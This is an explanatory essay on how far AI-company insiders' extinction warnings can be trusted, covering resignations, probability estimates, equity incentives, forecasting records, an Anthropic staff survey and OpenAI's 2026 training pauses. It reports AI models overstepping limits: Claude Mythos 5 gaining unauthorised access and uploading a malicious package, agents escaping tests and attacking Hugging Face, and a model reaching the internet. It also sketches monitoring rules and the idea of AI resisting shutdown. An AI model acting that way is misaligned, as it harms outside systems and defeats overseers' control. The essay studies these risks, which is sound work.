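*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered questions from the Associated Press. An Anthropic spokesperson later said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that the company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow development. Anthropic also supported a "lawful, verifiable" way for the industry to pace releases. This response answers a charge that the company is careless now better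 than it answers Coxon's prediction that competition will weaken its safeguards.

The day after he resigned, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests that were mistakenly connected to the open internet. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and the package ended up on 15 outside systems. Gonzales reports that Anthropic also withdrew its earlier statement that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. When researchers told Mythos 5 unambiguously that its actions were affecting the real internet, it mostly stopped. These incidents show that control of current models is imperfect, but they are much weaker evidence about superintelligence.

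### The probabilities other researchers gave

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was the colleague who put the risk above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He thought the risk from current models was low but worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that help build their own successors.

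Other current and former insiders made similar statements that month, but they were not all estimating the same thing.

| Person | Position | Outcome | Probability | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Human extinction | More than 10% | Next ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Human extinction | At least 10% | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | Human extinction | 10% is a reasonable estimate | None reported |
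| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 | Irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | "Very near term" |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | Human extinction | Doesn't know | None reported |

Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high". He gave it in a video for frominside.ai, a collection of testimonials by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Reuters described the collection in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, published in The Jerusalem Post. Hinton was speaking to the BBC, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

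Hubinger's estimate combines the chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years with the chance that it then kills everyone. If he thinks the chance of superintelligence is 50%, he must think the chance that it would kill everyone is more than 20%. A colleague who put that danger at 20%, but saw only a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2036, would estimate the overall risk at 2%. Their estimates would differ mainly because they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive.

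Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). People could permanently lose control of AI and still survive, so this is not an estimate of extinction. In 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10–20% (Fortune, 2023). His new statement suggests he thinks the danger is close, but it doesn't include a number that would show whether he also thinks the danger is larger.

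### Whether colleagues confirmed Coxon's account

Some of Coxon's colleagues later supported his account of what they believe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, also a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

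Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes two people who had left Google DeepMind. Anna Wang, who had moved to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone on the planet.

These statements are good evidence that serious fear of extinction is common in parts of at least two companies. We can't tell from them what share of employees feel it, because Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Turner all worked on safety, which is likely to attract worried people, and each knows some teams much better than others.

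They also confirm less than Coxon claimed. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" is at most about four years away, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Someone who thinks AI "could" kill everyone may put the chance at 1% or 50%. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* notes that nobody can independently verify the claim about executives' private fears. Marks's remark suggests that senior people are worried, but it doesn't suggest that they hide it.

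### Disagreement among insiders

Few current AI company researchers publicly rejected the warning. Wolfe declined to give a probability of extinction, but he called the pace of AI "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways it could go wrong. Outside the companies, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is the best-known dissenter with inside experience. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", because language models lacked basic abilities such as planning and an understanding of the physical world. Models have improved greatly since then, so his description of their limits may be out of date. His broader argument is that the field needs different methods to reach human-level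 intelligence. If he is right, superintelligence is less likely within ten years, and an estimate like Hubinger's should be lower.

Insiders who share the fear disagree more openly about what to do. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, while Coxon left the industry. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they worry about "less responsible" competitors. Coxon said this worry sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. If he is right, Anthropic has more room to slow down than its staff think.

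Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing amounted to "don't speed up a lot".

### Earlier departures

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, and he has warned about them ever since. He had thought human-level AI was decades away but had come to expect it sooner.

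Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He later founded the AI Futures Project. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned the following month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI at about the same time and started an AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

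Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever kept working on advanced AI after leaving OpenAI. A researcher who resigns over safety may therefore think that one company is too careless without thinking that everyone should stop developing advanced AI.

In February 2026, before Coxon left Anthropic, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left its safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". In a letter that Gizmodo quotes, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". His announcement reached about 1 million views and Leike's 6.1 million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg points out that a warning can spread because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true. Coxon attributed the response to timing, since his announcement came after several AI systems had escaped from their tests.

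People who resign in protest are also a poor sample of their colleagues. The LinkedIn figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind add up to about 26,000 employees. If only 1% of them thought their company was reckless, that would be 260 people, enough for one public resignation a month for more than 20 years. Steady resignations would look like widespread dissent even if the other 99% were content. But many worried employees may stay, and a count of resignations would not include them.

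### What keeps employees quiet

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that "vest", or become the employee's property, over time. Someone whose shares vest at $500,000 a year gives up that amount for every year she leaves early. After leaving, she may still not want to damage a company in which she owns a large stake. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

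Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so he would not profit if his warning made the company look powerful. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised more harshly than Anthropic. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Coxon's departure is stronger evidence of sincerity than Thomas's promise because Coxon had already given up his shares, although the publicity probably improved his other career options.

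Giving up money shows how strongly someone holds a belief, but the belief can still be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

Confidentiality agreements make warnings harder to check. A researcher can usually say that she is afraid but not describe the unreleased model or failed test that frightened her, so readers have to trust her judgement.

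Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. Before that, former employees' silence was very weak evidence that they had no criticisms.

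Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the country. Others keep quiet out of loyalty to their team or because they think their employer is more careful than its competitors. In the Palisade videos, employees said that companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. But an Anthropic researcher who warns of extinction now has some protection, because her chief executive has publicly called for slower progress.

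### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which was about the freedom to discuss risks and did not ask for a slowdown. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo was among them. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
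2. Employees should have an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Current and former employees should be free to raise concerns in public if they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they mainly cover illegal acts. A company that released a dangerous model after rushed testing might not be breaking any law, so an employee who exposed it might have no protection.

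OpenAI met much of the first commitment when it backed away from its non-disparagement terms, and some states have since passed whistleblower protections for AI employees. The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company would have to tolerate leaks whenever an employee reasonably concluded that internal channels had failed.

Employees have also become more willing to use their names. In 2024, all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, and Nanda was the only person then working at any of the companies who signed by name. About three-quarters of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day gave their names, though that letter was safer to sign because it criticised no employer and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Hubinger and Benton took a greater risk in September when they publicly backed a man who had just called their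 company irresponsible. They shared opinions rather than confidential documents, so their posts do not show whether a company would honour the fourth commitment.

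## How far insiders' judgement of the risk can be trusted

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, knows things about unreleased models that almost nobody outside the company can check. He also chose to work there, earns his living from AI safety and, like everyone else, has no record of forecasting extinctions. Each of these facts could distort his estimate or make it more accurate. Insiders deserve more trust on what AI systems can do now and may do soon than on whether those abilities will lead to catastrophe, which also depends on how governments, companies and criminals behave.

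### What insiders know

Insiders who work with a model months before its release can revise their estimates of the risk sooner than outsiders can. AI has recently advanced faster than most experts expected, so early access has probably pushed insiders' estimates up. It could also push them down, because insiders see safeguards that their companies don't describe in public.

However, a study from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), observes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive and how dangerous it is. This suggests that access to unreleased models does not settle these questions, because colleagues who share that access would otherwise agree more.

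Insiders can also misread what they see. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, and the programmers did not work for AI companies, but the result shows that people can use AI every day and still misjudge how much it helps. Sarma and colleagues add that most evidence about how far AI has automated AI research comes from company researchers, who have reasons to emphasise it. The companies keep the best data, such as records of code changes, to themselves. Insiders therefore probably overstate progress somewhat.

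### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, proposed that people's certainty about a technology depends on their distance from it. The people who build it know its faults and untested assumptions, so they have doubts. People one step away, such as managers who rely on the builders' reports, are more certain. People far away, or committed to a rival technology, also have doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance dips where the managers are.

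At a frontier AI company, an engineer who trains models would be among the people closest to the work, and an executive who reads her reports might be in MacKenzie's certainty trough. If MacKenzie is right, the engineer should be reluctant to call extinction either inevitable or impossible. Her estimate would therefore be less extreme, but not higher or lower on average.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie and say that their London survey supports him, with "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology". Their published results don't test this, because they report no question about how sure respondents were. The answers show that researchers disagree, for example about whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, but people can disagree while each is sure of their own answer.

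The survey also doesn't clearly compare people at different distances from frontier AI, since most respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, but this is a difference in opinion, not certainty. The closest measure of uncertainty is a question about training data, to which 5% of researchers and 25% of the British public answered "don't know". An uncertain public is consistent with MacKenzie's theory, because most people are far from the technology, but the comparison leaves out people one step away from it.

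To test MacKenzie's theory properly, researchers would need to ask engineers, executives and professors for a range instead of a single number. The theory would gain real support if engineers typically answered "between 1% and 40%" and executives "between 4% and 6%". Researchers can measure this kind of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a project that regularly asks more than 300 experts to forecast AI's progress and effects. The paper reports that uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variation.

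### Believers who join AI companies

Someone who thinks AI will never be very powerful has little reason to join OpenAI, so selection raises insiders' average estimate of AI's power. The effect on their estimates of danger is less clear. A company known for safety attracts worried people, but the most worried may refuse to build frontier AI at all.

A survey from February 2026 illustrates how much the selection of respondents can matter. Before a conference on existential risk, 59 leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace's team gave a similar outcome a median probability of 5%. One of the conference's organisers agreed with a critic that the guest list heavily favoured people with a particular set of beliefs.

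Some of the gap has other causes. The conference question covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, while Grace's team asked only about AI. People who study a danger for years may also understand it better than people who don't. The survey can't separate the effect of that expertise from the effect of selection, because the people who chose this work are largely the people who know most about it.

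Asking new employees to estimate the risk on their first day and again two years later would help separate the views people bring to the company from the effect of working there. Some of that effect might come from the influence of colleagues rather than from the evidence.

Selection may matter less for forecasts of progress. In LEAP's first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry gave similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia, so the result is weak evidence about insiders in particular.

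### Shares, status and the claim that warnings are marketing

Money can bias an insider's estimate of the risk in either direction. An employee with valuable shares has a reason to believe that her company will handle the danger well, which lowers her estimate of the risk. She may be sincere, because people easily find arguments for what they want to be true. Her status may also depend on building better models, and few people like to think that their best work is harmful. But her shares are worth more if investors expect AI to transform the economy, which gives her a reason to overestimate its power. Anthropic's recent sale of shares to the public strengthens both incentives. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) calls that sale the biggest in history.

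Some critics argue that even warnings of extinction are a form of advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and that attracts investors. The warnings are usually about future models, so customers need not worry about the one they are using. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that some of the grandest claims about AI may be made with "at least one eye on marketing".

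Marketing explains boasts about AI's power better than it explains warnings about losing control. An arms manufacturer may advertise that its missiles are deadly, but not that they might hit the buyer. Marketing also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell are worried. In 2016, years before ChatGPT made AI a mass-market product, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth for the freedom to criticise OpenAI. City AM reported Coxon's warning as a problem for Anthropic's share sale.

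Marketing may still influence which warnings a company publishes and when. But a company can profit from a true warning, so a commercial motive doesn't show that the danger is invented, though it is a reason to look for independent evidence. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Hubinger had little to gain by saying that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to align superintelligence, whereas an employee who praises her company's safeguards may be protecting the value of her shares.

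### Familiarity with safety research

Some safety researchers suspect that experts who dismiss the danger have never studied the arguments for it. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he invited. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

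One question was about instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, a system told to cure a disease and one told to sell advertising might both resist being switched off, because that would stop them from completing their tasks, even though nobody gave either of them survival as a goal. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, which overstates how unfamiliar Field found respondents to be with the concept.

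Experts who knew the concept were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect inverse link. It accounts for about 5% of the differences in opinion. These experts were also less likely to believe that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, and that correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.30. Familiarity with safety research therefore tends to go with a higher estimate of the risk, but the link is weak.

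That correlation doesn't show who is right, or even that learning the arguments makes people worry. The safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a fellowship in their subject, both knew the concepts and worried about catastrophe, so a few people could account for part of the link. Even if studying the arguments persuades people, the arguments could be wrong. People who know the most about astrology are probably the most likely to believe in it. A sceptic could also use the same survey to argue the opposite, because the most worried experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

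Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about powerful technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This counts against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for years of study.

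### The record on AI progress

Past forecasts offer a more direct test of expert judgement. In 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

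| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the experts underestimated it less. This may simply be because the experts expected fast change everywhere. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

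Newer forecasts have also been too cautious. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI released a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about a year after the experts answered. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Some forecasters gave low numbers because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, so part of the error may come from how they read the question.

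In spring 2026, the median forecast among LEAP's experts was that by the end of the year AI could complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, on METR's measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

Forecasts for a single year have sometimes been very accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecaster expected a score of 40% on a test of extremely hard mathematics, and the best system scored 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%. That error matters more than most because hacking is a dangerous capability.

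Company leaders have tended to make the opposite mistake, predicting progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, lists as misses Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its score of one success in five is not a fair measure of leaders' accuracy. Amodei's forecast was too early but not baseless, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by June 2026. Murphy and colleagues found that most LEAP forecasts were far more conservative than company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. On this record, a reader might reasonably expect progress to be slower than the leaders predict but faster than the typical outside expert expects.

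### Predicting capabilities and predicting catastrophe

People who predict AI progress well are not necessarily good at predicting disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Experts in the tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%, according to Longterm Wiki. The two groups had similar short-term records, so those records don't show which figure to trust. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project by the institute, in which worried experts put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

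Forecasting a catastrophe requires predictions about people as well as machines, and these predictions can be wrong even a year ahead. For 2025, the typical forecast was about right on AI test scores, too low on companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

LEAP has tried to separate the two kinds of prediction. In May and June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, it asked forecasters for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered once assuming that AI would still be only a capable assistant in 2030, and once assuming that it would match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

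| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A forecaster can be optimistic about rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in the panel's next round, forecasters associated rapid progress with a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

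The table gives a rough idea of how much an insider's private knowledge could justify raising an estimate of the risk. An outsider who accepts these figures and thinks progress has a 30% chance of being rapid and a 70% chance of being slow would put the risk for 2100 at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. If she joined a frontier AI company and its unreleased models convinced her that progress would be rapid, her estimate would rise to 10%. To reach 25%, she would also have to believe that people will handle powerful AI worse than the panel expects, and she would learn much less about that from seeing a model early.

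Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, while the panel puts the chance of a less severe disaster by 2050 at 5%, even if progress is rapid. Most of that gap must come from different views about what happens once AI is very powerful. Hubinger's work does bear on one part of that question, whether anyone knows how to make such systems safe, so his statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is more reliable than his probability of extinction.

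## How employees' views have affected AI companies

Employees' views can affect a frontier AI company as evidence in its risk assessments, through pressure on managers, or because managers share those views. In 2026, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that one of its models posed little danger. That year, senior researchers who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* also led a debate about limits on AI. There is much less evidence that pressure from ordinary staff changed what companies did. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, but it attributed the pauses to security incidents and a new model's hacking ability.

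### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, starting with AI research. It relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees because the model already scored near the top on most of the company's usual tests, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 participants gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. It then stated that none of the 16 believed the model met the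 threshold. However, one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

The survey's respondents were told that their answers would help decide whether the model belonged at ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stricter safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. If it had been less confident, it would have had to produce a more comprehensive risk report.

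METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the survey could support it. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, they would all have ticked "unlikely", even though 40% is not a low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

Anthropic also checked only the answers that implied a higher risk. If someone had misread the question and ticked "unlikely" when they thought the model was close to replacing a researcher, the mistake would have stayed in the results. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

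The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees also knew that a worrying answer could mean more work and delay for their own company.

A different error could have made the model look more capable than it was, because Anthropic's staff may overrate their tools, as the programmers in METR's earlier trial did. That would make a finding of low risk more likely to be correct. But METR especially doubted that people could judge the limits of a model they had hardly used, and nobody knows which error was larger.

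The question was also too narrow, because AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing any researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. By June, Anthropic was reporting something close to this, with Claude able to match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but much weaker at choosing goals. An employee could truthfully have answered that such a model could not replace a colleague, even if it had doubled her team's speed.

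METR accepted the low estimate of risk because of other evidence. Its own tests had found that the model was not capable enough, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of science. METR's review was not fully independent because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but Anthropic removed nothing from it.

### Estimates of how much AI speeds up research

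Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI increases their output. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Claude Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, The Decoder reports. In the August 2025 survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the average reported productivity gain was 50%. The questions differed, but the increase is large enough to suggest a real change.

Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before the company introduced coding agents. Anthropic calls that number "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and thinks the true gain is somewhat less than fourfold.

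A survey by METR (2026) gives another reason for caution. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that this is because they know its research on how badly people judge such gains. If so, learning about that research might lower other people's estimates too.

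Anthropic has started to publish measurements that depend less on opinion. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its internal risk teams'.

Outside evaluators may still be unable to show the public what they found. Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations,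 and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it.

### Company support for the July letter

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within about a day of its publication. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would "need to pace the rate of AI advancement". It also hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that its chief executive had signed and that its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the same need.

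Neither endorsement committed the company to slowing down, and neither looks like a concession to staff. OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. According to Axios, on 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter appeared, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. Its employees were supporting a position the company already held. They may have persuaded their managers in private before June, or the managers may have persuaded them.

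Staff pressure is easier to recognise when managers first resist a demand and then give way, as OpenAI's managers did over the company's non-disparagement terms in 2024. The July letter can't be judged this way because its signatories made no demand of their employers.

Sam Altman began talking about slowing down after the attack on Hugging Face. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said on a podcast that AI developers might have to pace their work so that society had time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". In September, he told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) writes that this more cautious attitude followed resignations and researchers' viral warnings, as well as reports of agents escaping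 from their tests. The timing is consistent with employees having influenced Altman, since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic three days before the article appeared, but Siddiqui cites no one at OpenAI who says that the warnings changed his mind.

Altman has also said that pacing does not mean stopping. He supports safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

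### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three separate interruptions:

- Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped frontier models in its research computers from doing work that could run code or reach the internet. It allowed some of this work again fairly quickly, under tighter controls.
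- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards it for good results.
- It put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. That run was still on hold on 18 August.

The main reasons the company gave were the attack itself and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to hack at the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might have reached that level. It then required its strictest security for Astra and kept many Astra projects paused until they met the new standard.

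OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff are expected to pause the work if the monitoring system reports a serious security violation that they can't rule out within 30 minutes.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. The company began it after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

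OpenAI didn't mention employees' opinions in its August explanation. The letter also can't explain the company's first restrictions, which it imposed immediately after the attack. If staff pressure were the main cause of pauses, Anthropic would have been more likely to stop than OpenAI, since a much larger share of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter. Instead, Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, did pause.

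An incident probably triggered each pause, but employees' views may have made the pauses longer or broader. After a breach, a company can fix the faulty system or halt a whole class of training, and worried managers are more likely to halt training. Two weeks before the second pause, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the letter's signatories, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios. Testing whether such views affected the pauses would require records of OpenAI's internal discussions.

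### The proposal for limits based on perplexity

Senior insiders' influence is clearer in the proposals that followed. On 22 November, Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where it stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify it.

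A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave the three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they also call "loss".

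The table shows figures from Pachocki's post, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each figure into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
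| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

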